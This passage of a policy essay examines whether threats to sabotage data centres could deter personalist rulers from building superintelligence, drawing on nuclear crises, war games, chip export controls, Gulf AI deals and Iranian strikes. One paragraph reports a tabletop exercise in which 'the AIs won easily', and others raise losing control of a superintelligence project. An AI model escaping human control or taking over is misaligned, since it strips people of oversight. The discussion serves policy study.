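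Killing Khamenei may also have made Iran's leadership more interested in nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies think his son Mojtaba is more willing to pursue them, according to Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026). In July, Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported a stronger assessment, that he wants a warhead for a long-range missile. These judgements come from a government at war with Iran, and Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. But influential Iranians now openly call for one, and Sharifi, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, finds that Khamenei's death weakened the political taboo against it.

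The new leader could also be harder to reach. DW (2026) reported that the air strike that killed his father disfigured him, and that he was still hidden from public view when Iranians prepared to bury the elder Khamenei. A ruler in hiding presumably sees fewer people and relies more on those who control access to him.

### Which view fits which case

| Ruler and crisis | What he stood to lose | What he heard | Threat he faced | What he did | Better fit |
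|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam, Kuwait, 1990–91 | His regime, he believed, even if he did nothing | Little bad news; raw intelligence | Vague before the invasion, then war | Invaded and refused to leave | Misperception |
| Saddam, chemical weapons, 1991 | His regime, if the coalition took Baghdad | Perhaps not Bush's letter | Removal, and hints of nuclear attack | Kept the weapons for an emergency | Survival, but not mainly because of the threat |
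| Mao, 1969 | His safety and China's nuclear sites | That a big attack was unlikely; later, that Moscow was discussing one | Soviet nuclear strike | Attacked a patrol, then negotiated | Survival, after an initial gamble |
| Kim, 2017 | His life | Unknown | Destruction of his country | Kept testing but attacked nobody | Survival |
| Putin, February 2022 | Little, he probably thought | That Ukraine would collapse | Sanctions | Invaded | Misperception of Ukraine |
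| Putin, autumn 2022 | Possibly his position, after a defeat | Unclear | "Catastrophic consequences" | Made nuclear threats, then retreated | Survival |
| Khamenei, 2025–26 | His life | That foreign spies had penetrated his regime | Renewed attack | Negotiated but kept inspectors out | Unclear |

The misperception view best explains how crises start. Saddam and Putin both began wars based on bad information, and neither faced a clear military threat from the United States beforehand. The survival view better explains what rulers do once they can see that the next step might kill them. Mao, Kim and Putin all stopped short of that step. Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait is the main exception, though he seems to have expected to survive the war, and he did.

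The outcome also depended on what the threat was meant to achieve. These rulers often refrained from acts that looked suicidal, but no threat alone made a ruler give up a weapons programme in these crises, probably because the rulers thought their programmes protected them.

### Famous crises are a poor sample

Successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to study. Suppose rulers consider 100 acts of aggression and give up 80 of them because of a foreign threat. The other 20 become crises, and in 10 of those the ruler defies the threat. A historian who studied only the crises would conclude that deterrence fails half the time, although the true figure is 10 per cent.

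The absence of nuclear war, however, can make these rulers look safer than they are. Only three nuclear-armed rulers in the table, Mao, Kim and Putin, came through nuclear crises without nuclear use. If each crisis had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all three would still have been about 51 per cent. Narang and Sagan discuss the argument that no nuclear state has yet faced a threat serious enough to make nuclear use attractive. If that is true, the record is weak evidence of how a ruler would behave when he was about to lose power.

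The sources are also uneven. Historians have Saddam's tapes only because he lost a war, but they have no comparable records for Kim or Putin, who may have been better informed than Saddam or just as badly deceived.

### Threatening a ruler's data centres

A threat to disable data centres differs from a nuclear threat because it has no clear red line and because no government is known to have attacked a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence. The nuclear cases can therefore support only tentative conclusions about AI.

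Getting a warning to the ruler may be hard. Bush's warning to Saddam Hussein was in writing and named the forbidden acts, but Saddam may never have read it. A warning about automated AI research would be much more technical and easier to soften. Rivals should probably send it through several channels rather than rely on one foreign minister. Mao's case suggests that a ruler may also take a threat more seriously if he learns that the other side has discussed it with third parties.

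Saddam burned the oil fields despite the warning in Bush's letter, and he stayed in power. If rivals announced several red lines for AI and then ignored the first violation, a ruler might reasonably doubt the rest. Small acts of sabotage could show that the rivals were serious, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. But Nixon's alert shows how easily a government can fail to understand a signal that nobody has explained.

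The threat of sabotage might not deter even a ruler who fully understood it. On the survival view, he is cautious when he fears for his own life or power, and losing a data centre would usually threaten neither. The threat might be more believable than a nuclear one because carrying it out would be less terrible, but it would also be less frightening. Rivals could try to compensate by threatening him personally, but he might then copy Kim's law and promise automatic retaliation for any attack on his leadership or his computers. This would be especially dangerous with AI because developers often can't tell at once whether a failure is an attack or an ordinary fault.

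If sabotage is secret, a ruler can back down without public humiliation, which might make revenge less likely. But the managers of the damaged project could tell him that it had merely broken down, and then he wouldn't know that anyone was trying to deter him. Managers could also blame sabotage for their own mistakes, and he might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

Iran is the best recent example of what can go wrong after an attack. The strikes wrecked large, visible plants, but outsiders lost track of the enriched uranium, which is much easier to move. Rivals could lose track of copies of an AI model at least as easily, and if an attack on data centres also ended inspections, they might know less than before about what the ruler still had.

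## What experiments, war games and simulations add

Experiments let researchers change one feature of a decision at a time. Researchers can't do this with real cases, for example by rerunning the Kuwait crisis with a better-informed Saddam or giving one of two similar countries a dictator. But experiments need a substitute for the ruler, and researchers have used elected politicians, officials, members of the public and, lately, AI systems. Officials know how governments work but are hard to recruit in large numbers, while members of the public are easy to recruit but have no experience of such decisions. Few people in either group have purged a rival or expect to be killed if they lose their job.

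The gap between officials and the public may matter less than it seems. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually reacted similarly to the same change in a scenario. A personalist ruler could still react very differently from either group.

### How politicians and officials respond to threats

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports an experiment in which British members of Parliament (MPs) imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO countries not to help. Each MP saw one randomly chosen version of the warning. Some versions were ambiguous, and others explicitly threatened nuclear war, in some cases with a computer system controlling the launch. The MPs found the explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous ones, and the explicit threats made them more willing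 to give in. Two samples of the British public reacted in much the same way.

Automating the launch seemed to make the threat even more effective, but this result was inconsistent across the three samples. Elite samples are also small, since there are only 650 MPs. If a researcher split 100 MPs evenly between two versions of a threat, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way, so only a large effect would be detectable.

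The clearer result for MAIM is that these MPs took a specific warning more seriously than a vague one, though Hendrycks and Khoja may still be right that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. The experiment also suggests that a personalist ruler who lacks audience costs could make his threats more believable to foreigners by handing the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, name Russia as a country that might do this. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent called Dead Hand, which would pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. Rendall and colleagues add that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

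These MPs were responding to a dictator's threat, so their answers don't show how a dictator would respond to one. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo came closer to testing the effect of accountability in an experiment that gave members of Israel's parliament a military crisis scenario and randomly varied what the public wanted. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected to suffer heavy political damage if they defied public opinion. So accountability does change decisions, but it can push a leader towards war as well as away from it, and a ruler who can ignore the public can also ignore its demands for revenge.

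Status may affect powerful people differently than McDermott's argument about shame suggests. Jonathan Renshon tested political and military leaders attending a course at Harvard. Fear of losing status made them more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, but having power in the experiment protected them from the worst of this effect. A course participant's temporary power is very unlike a dictator's, and losing status in a classroom is much milder than being publicly humiliated by a foreign president. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that power makes every bias worse.

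### Overconfidence without a dictator

McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that personalist rulers are especially prone to overconfidence, because their instincts served them well on the way to power and their advisers are afraid to contradict them. She cites experimental war games in which players generally overestimated their chances and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Both tendencies were stronger among men.

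Ordinary officials are overconfident too. McDermott also cites a study by Jeffrey Friedman of about 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, who made more than 60,000 judgements. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training substantially improved their accuracy. Nobody has given a personalist ruler the same test, so the size of the gap between his overconfidence and theirs is unknown. McDermott argues that he is the least likely person to sit through the training, and that seems hard to dispute.

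The most useful war game for thinking about AI sabotage is probably one by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023). They simulated a nuclear crisis with 580 players, and varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but became more interested in automation and in delegating launch authority. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon were more dangerous, because that confidence encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

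If the same holds for AI, a ruler whose officials exaggerate their ability to sabotage a foreign data centre could be more dangerous than one who fears sabotage of his own. His cyber commanders would have strong reasons to exaggerate, and he might not discover a flaw in a cyber weapon until he used it, whereas an army's failures are visible on the battlefield.

### Psychic numbing and the prominence effect

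People's concern rises with the first few deaths, then grows more and more slowly as the number increases, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people decided how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The respondents were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

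Numbing could weaken deterrence by punishment. A threat to kill twice as many of a ruler's citizens may not seem twice as bad to him, so rivals would gain little by threatening more deaths. Numbing might also make warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone less effective. But the experiments mostly concern strangers, and the ruler would die too, so officials trying to persuade him might do better to talk about his own death than about the deaths of eight billion others.

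The prominence effect is a tendency to choose the option that does best on the value that is easiest to defend, even if people would accept a different trade-off after careful thought. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath (1988) described two road safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of respondents chose the first. Other respondents had to name the cost that would make the first programme exactly as good as the second. Nearly all of them gave a figure below $55 million, which implies that they preferred the cheaper programme.

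National security is usually the easiest value to defend in a nuclear crisis. McDermott writes that leaders can then justify enormous violence as protection for their own people. Officials might defend a superintelligence project in the same way and, once they had labelled it a matter of security, give little weight to the danger of losing control of it.

It is less clear that the prominence effect is worse in a personalist autocracy. McDermott traces it to the need to justify decisions to oneself and to others, and a ruler who answers to nobody has less need to justify himself to others. He might find it easier than an elected leader to give up a security advantage in exchange for something harder to explain. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, raise similar psychological concerns about Donald Trump during the war in Iran.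 Such concerns may therefore apply to any leader who can order a nuclear strike alone.

The way options are presented also affects people's choices. In a survey by Slovic and Post, described in Scientific American, Americans considered whether to save US troops by killing Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon. At first, each choice involved a strike that would kill either 100,000 civilians or two million. When the researchers listed both strikes together with the option of not striking, more people chose to kill 100,000. That strike probably looked moderate beside the larger one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examines the same kind of comparison, along with numbing, in experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans.

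The respondents were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, but the result suggests a risk beyond flattery. An official who drew up a ruler's list of responses to a foreign AI project could make a cyberattack on a data centre look restrained by putting it next to a missile strike, even if every fact on the list was correct.

AI could add to these problems. In a book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions are a terrible basis for nuclear decisions and that social media makes them more likely. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) extend the concern to current AI systems, which could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, flood them with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. These risks also apply to elected presidents. A personalist ruler who distrusts his advisers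 might rely on an AI system even more heavily, but that is a guess.

### Who plays the ruler in AI war games

MIRI's doubts about sabotage draw on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Teams playing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other, and MIRI describes the result as a stable dynamic in which both kept developing AI. In these games, the prospect of sabotage didn't deter either side. However, the damage an attack does in a game depends partly on the rules or on judgements by the people running it, so the games are better evidence that players are willing to attack than of what a real attack would achieve.

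One participant in the AI Futures tabletop exercise has described two sessions in which one country's leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI. In the first, it was the American leadership, which led an international pause that kept humans in control. In the second, it was China's, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought this was because China had less leverage. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a well-informed ruler may be unable to stop a race if his country is in a weak position.

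The research organisation RAND has published several exercises with more formal designs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants face a national security crisis caused by advanced AI. They play the heads of American departments and agencies, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. RAND used the same format for four runs of an exercise about a robot insurgency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

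These exercises are useful rehearsals for a government that decides by committee, but none of their stated designs gives a player the incentives of a personalist ruler. In the American version, nobody has to play the president. The staff work is meant to help the players, whereas frightened staff in a real ministry might be trying to protect themselves.

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) came closer to reproducing the information problem that personalist rulers face. In this game about a crisis in the Arctic, an AI system played Russia against human players on the NATO side. Over five turns covering about 24 hours, the organisers deliberately gave everyone, including the AI, incomplete information. But incomplete information is a poor substitute for flattering information, because a player who knows that facts are missing may become more cautious, while one who hears only good news will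 probably become bolder. The exercise also checked whether the AI's behaviour matched recognisable Russian practice, which is a reasonable test of realism but can't show how a Russian leader would behave with different incentives.

Simulations in which language models play every side don't yet fill the gap, because nobody seems to have published one that varies the type of regime. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, varies the number of players, the time horizon and whether the players can communicate.

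### The experiment that would help most

A more direct test would put many people through the same AI crisis and vary only whether the leader is accountable and whether the briefings are accurate. Each participant would lead a country that could start a secret superintelligence project. A scripted rival would warn that it will sabotage the project. Researchers would record whether participants started the project, whether the warning made them stop, and whether they let in inspectors or retaliated.

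Accountable leaders would bear the whole loss if the project failed, and other players with a stake in the country could replace them. Unaccountable leaders would bear only half the loss and could not be removed. The two groups would therefore differ in both their share of the loss and their risk of removal. Personalist rule often combines these differences, but a later experiment could separate them. An accurate briefing would give the true chance of success and the rival's exact warning, while a filtered briefing would overstate the chance of success and describe the warning as routine.

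The invented payoffs used earlier, a gain of 100 for success and a loss of 60 for failure, could set the difficulty. The true chance of success would be 10 per cent, but the figure in the filtered briefing would be 30 per cent. A leader who maximised expected points would behave as follows.

| Leader | Accurate briefing (10%) | Filtered briefing (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable, bears the whole loss | 10 − 54 = −44: stops | 30 − 42 = −12: stops |
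| Unaccountable, bears half the loss | 10 − 27 = −17: stops | 30 − 21 = +9: starts |

As in the earlier example, only the combination defeats deterrence. Real participants might behave differently, and their departures from the table would be the most informative results. If unaccountable leaders with accurate briefings often started the project, they would be taking a bad bet even by their own reckoning. That would suggest overconfidence or a taste for risk, which better warnings might not correct.

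If 50 per cent of unaccountable leaders and 30 per cent of accountable ones started the project, the experiment would need about 180 leaders in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 720 to detect an equally large extra effect from combining poor accountability with bad briefings. Researchers could hardly recruit that many officials, so the main version would have to use members of the public, with a smaller group of current or former officials to check whether they reacted similarly.

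Filtered briefings also raise a practical problem, because many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants. The researchers could warn everyone that some briefings might be slanted, without saying which. This would be fairly realistic, since Saddam knew that his scientists weren't telling him everything. A more ambitious version would use real people as advisers and tie their pay to the leader's approval. If the advisers began to hide bad news without being told to, the experiment would have reproduced the dictator's dilemma instead of assuming it.

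Prize money can't reproduce the fear of exile or execution, and volunteers haven't fought their way to power, so the experiment would be poor at estimating how often a real ruler would defy a threat. It should be better at showing which remedy helps, because researchers could repeat it with a clearer warning, a second source of information, stronger sabotage or a promise of safety for the leader. If a second source of information stopped most of the leaders who had received filtered briefings, MAIM's supporters would have good reason to work on reaching the ruler directly. If only stronger sabotage stopped them, the case for denying such a ruler the chips in advance would look better.

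## How chip controls and AI diplomacy with autocracies have worked so far

The United States already denies advanced chips to some autocracies. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it cut Russia off from most American chip technology after the invasion of Ukraine that year. It has also approved conditional chip sales to Gulf monarchies and begun talking to China about AI risks. None of this cleanly tests the effect of personalist rule, because nobody can observe what China would have done under a leader whom the party could restrain.

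### Four years of controls on China

The controls aim to keep companies based in China from getting the compute to develop and run the most advanced models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term expansion of the controls "in fits and starts". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls. The main decisions changed which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could lawfully buy.

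| Date | American decision | Best Nvidia AI chip lawfully on sale in China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict the most advanced AI chips | A800 and later H800, versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Restrict those versions too | H20, a much weaker chip |
| April 2025 | Require a licence for the H20 | None of note |
| Summer 2025 | Allow the H20 again, for a share of the revenue | H20 |
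| December 2025 | Allow the H200, for a larger share | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Restrict chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | H200, with a licence |

By the measure the controls use, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese companies could therefore buy a much better chip in 2026 than in 2024, despite the overall trend. The Biden administration also announced a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the scheme, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

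Few Chinese companies seem to want the H200. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributes the lack of orders to China's efforts to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. He had a political interest in playing down the sales, but his explanation is consistent with Chinese officials discouraging companies from buying the H20 in 2025. If Bessent is right, China is accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off. That choice also weakens American leverage, because the United States can't threaten to withdraw chips that China isn't buying.

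### Where China's compute comes from

Public figures on China's compute are rough. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) puts China's own production of AI compute at about 4 per cent of America's and says that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that its companies smuggled in or used remotely. He gives no source for either claim, and the second seems doubtful because it leaves little room for legal purchases. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, although that included products other than AI chips.

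Smuggling is still substantial. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether advanced Nvidia chips ended up in China. A headline in The Information links a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy about 225,000 chips, though some of the money presumably went on other equipment.

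ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. But in November 2026 Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

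The main advantage of chip controls is that they don't require Xi's consent, but they do depend on American leaders being willing to annoy him. A foreign ruler might be able to weaken the controls just by making good relations with him seem valuable.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could often rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, his administration issued a rule to stop these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. That attribution may reflect the dispute with Commerce.

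The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The same applies to companies from Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

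"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of what the rule calls total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Based on the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a cluster of that size could pass the treaty's training limit in about 15 days. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company could presumably still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

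According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is therefore too early to say whether the rule works.

Chip controls also do little about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits indirectly from chips it never had. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these developers, and outsiders can't tell how much of their progress came from distillation. The developers would still have needed chips of their own to train and run the resulting models.

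### Delay, cost and a ruler's aims

The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from China, where Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had been the ban on advanced chips, never money. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, buy them from smugglers or use weaker ones, but each option adds expense or trouble. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The controls probably account for some of this lead, but nobody can say how much, because American companies also started with more chips and money.

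There is no similar evidence that the controls changed what Xi wants. In 2017, five years before the controls began, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its latest five-year plan, the government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The controls target capability, so this isn't really a failure, but any time they gain will be wasted unless governments use it for something else.

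Some American policymakers hope that chip controls will eventually change China's intentions too. By Mahmood's account, they want to extend the American lead in AI to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China accepts a deal before the terms get worse. He objects that rivals have usually limited strategic weapons when they were roughly equal, or when one of them concluded that it couldn't win. Personalist rule adds another difficulty, because a ruler who is losing may gamble instead of accepting a deal, or may be too misinformed to know that he is losing.

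### Russia and North Korea

Russia has far less compute than China and can't make competitive AI chips. In 2021 Yandex, its largest internet company, had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. Since the sanctions of 2022, Russian buyers have relied on intermediaries. Bloomberg found that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Each can hold eight advanced chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000, which is a small number by American standards but more than twice the number in Yandex's three supercomputers.

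Mahmood puts Russia as much as four years behind the United States and China, and reports that Ukrainian drones recently did considerable damage to three Yandex data centres. He gives no source for either claim.

Denying Russia chips has probably kept it weak in AI, but it hasn't made Putin less interested in it. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2025 he was still calling for Russian models so that the country wouldn't depend on foreign ones. The sanctions didn't end his war in Ukraine either.

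There is no reliable public estimate of North Korea's computing power. Its researchers have published work on machine learning, and American AI companies have caught North Koreans using their chatbots to get remote jobs under false identities and earn money for the regime. Chip controls can't prevent this because the chatbots run on chips that stay in America. The useful defence is to check customers' identities, though these customers are practised at faking them.

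### Chips for Gulf rulers

In the Gulf, the United States has tried to influence autocrats by supplying chips. In May 2025, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the terms. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and several American companies would help operate it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would get the compute. The two governments would strengthen checks on customers, and the UAE promised strict measures against diversion.

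According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster.

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Gulf data centre projects go ahead despite the risks of war* in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

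These arrangements have few domestic checks. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother, controls G42 and is the country's national security adviser. When the campus was announced, he also chaired the country's AI council. An Emirati official who suspected G42 of diverting chips would have to accuse one of the most powerful men in the country. The safeguards therefore depend largely on the American companies that supply and run the machines.

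By late 2026 the Americans' role was less settled than the announcements had suggested. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the campus, but in September it still hadn't signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The Russian news agency Prime (2026), in *OpenAI pauses plans to lease a data centre in the UAE*, cited a Financial Times report that the company had paused the plan because of war damage to similar sites. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress.

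### The order that switched off two models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreigners' access to AI. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

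The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The order wasn't aimed at any particular ruler, so there is no evidence that it changed a ruler's behaviour. It showed that Washington can cut off a hosted model within days and without anyone's agreement. But Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so American customers lost access too. A government would hesitate to use a measure this broad to punish a single autocrat. The episode also gave rulers a new reason to prefer models they can download and keep, and Chinese companies offer several good ones.

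### Does foreign operation restrain a ruler better than a promise?

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) treats the Abu Dhabi project as a case of a ruler renting AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, an American software company, are due to operate the data centre, so the people running it would answer partly to Washington. This has an advantage over a written agreement because the operators can stop work if the ruler breaks the rules, without having to persuade him.

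However, the machines are on the ruler's territory, so he could seize them. In March 2022 Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines keep hundreds of planes leased from foreign companies, worth about $10 billion, despite the lease contracts. A data centre would be harder to keep running than an airliner if its chips needed regular digital licences from abroad, as some compute governance proposals would require. Without such a requirement, local engineers could probably keep using the chips for some time.

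Suppose, with invented numbers, that American supplies and services are worth 10 a year to a ruler. If his own staff run the data centre, breaking the agreement gives him a one-off gain of 60, so he will break it if he expects less than six more years in power. If Americans run it, seizing it gains him only 25, because he loses their software and expertise. He will then seize it only if he expects less than two and a half more years in power. Foreign operation makes a secure ruler more likely to keep the agreement, but a ruler who thinks he is about to fall may still break it.

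The threat to withdraw also has to be credible. Al-Monitor reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed energy and government deals in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 while the company sought Gulf investors (*OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*, 2026). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). A company that needs a ruler's money will be reluctant to switch off his computers, although the US government could order it to.

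A ruler may even welcome foreign operators. Gunitsky compares them to the foreign guards whom autocrats have long hired because they have no local following and so are less likely to join a coup. The UAE's prime minister has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. If that happens, cutting off access to the AI would disrupt the whole state, which would make the threat more frightening but also harder to carry out.

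Foreign operation seems better than a promise at preventing the diversion of chips that the operators control, but it gives them no say over chips the ruler obtains elsewhere. The operators may also not object to the uses that matter most to him, such as watching his opponents.

### Iran's attacks on data centres

The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran launched drones at Gulf targets that included American data centres, damaging two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

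Six months after the first attacks, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and the company said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. But by then most customers had moved their work to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AI developers could move a trained model in the same way.

Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so its attacks are only weak evidence about whether MAIM would deter a ruler. They do support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are vulnerable, since drones were enough to damage them. The data centres belonged to an American company but stood in Gulf states, so each strike affected two countries. A model of a standoff between two superpowers leaves out this complication.

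In April Iran's armed forces made a more specific threat, releasing a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, which wasn't publicly known. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. OpenAI, which has to satisfy investors, reportedly paused its plans, while the UAE's rulers continued construction. This roughly fits the idea that unaccountable rulers are harder to deter, but the UAE had already committed far more to the site than OpenAI had, which could also explain the difference.

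The UAE is changing the design, however. The Straits Times reports that the country will probably spread the campus across several locations after the first phase, and that officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. All these measures would help against drones, but several would also make a data centre harder for inspectors or foreign intelligence services to find and watch. A ruler who has just come under attack has good reason to resist the draft treaty's requirement to gather his chips in declared facilities.

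### Dialogue without verification

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. They reached a deal about a week later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred name for AI, and a separate channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

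Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Lonergan classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She doesn't consider it arms control because it includes no verification or enforcement. The American government seems to want nothing stronger. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

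Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rule tightened controls on rented chips, and still reached an agreement. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same interview he described this more narrowly, as a ban on launching "major" military operations without a human. The idea extends a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

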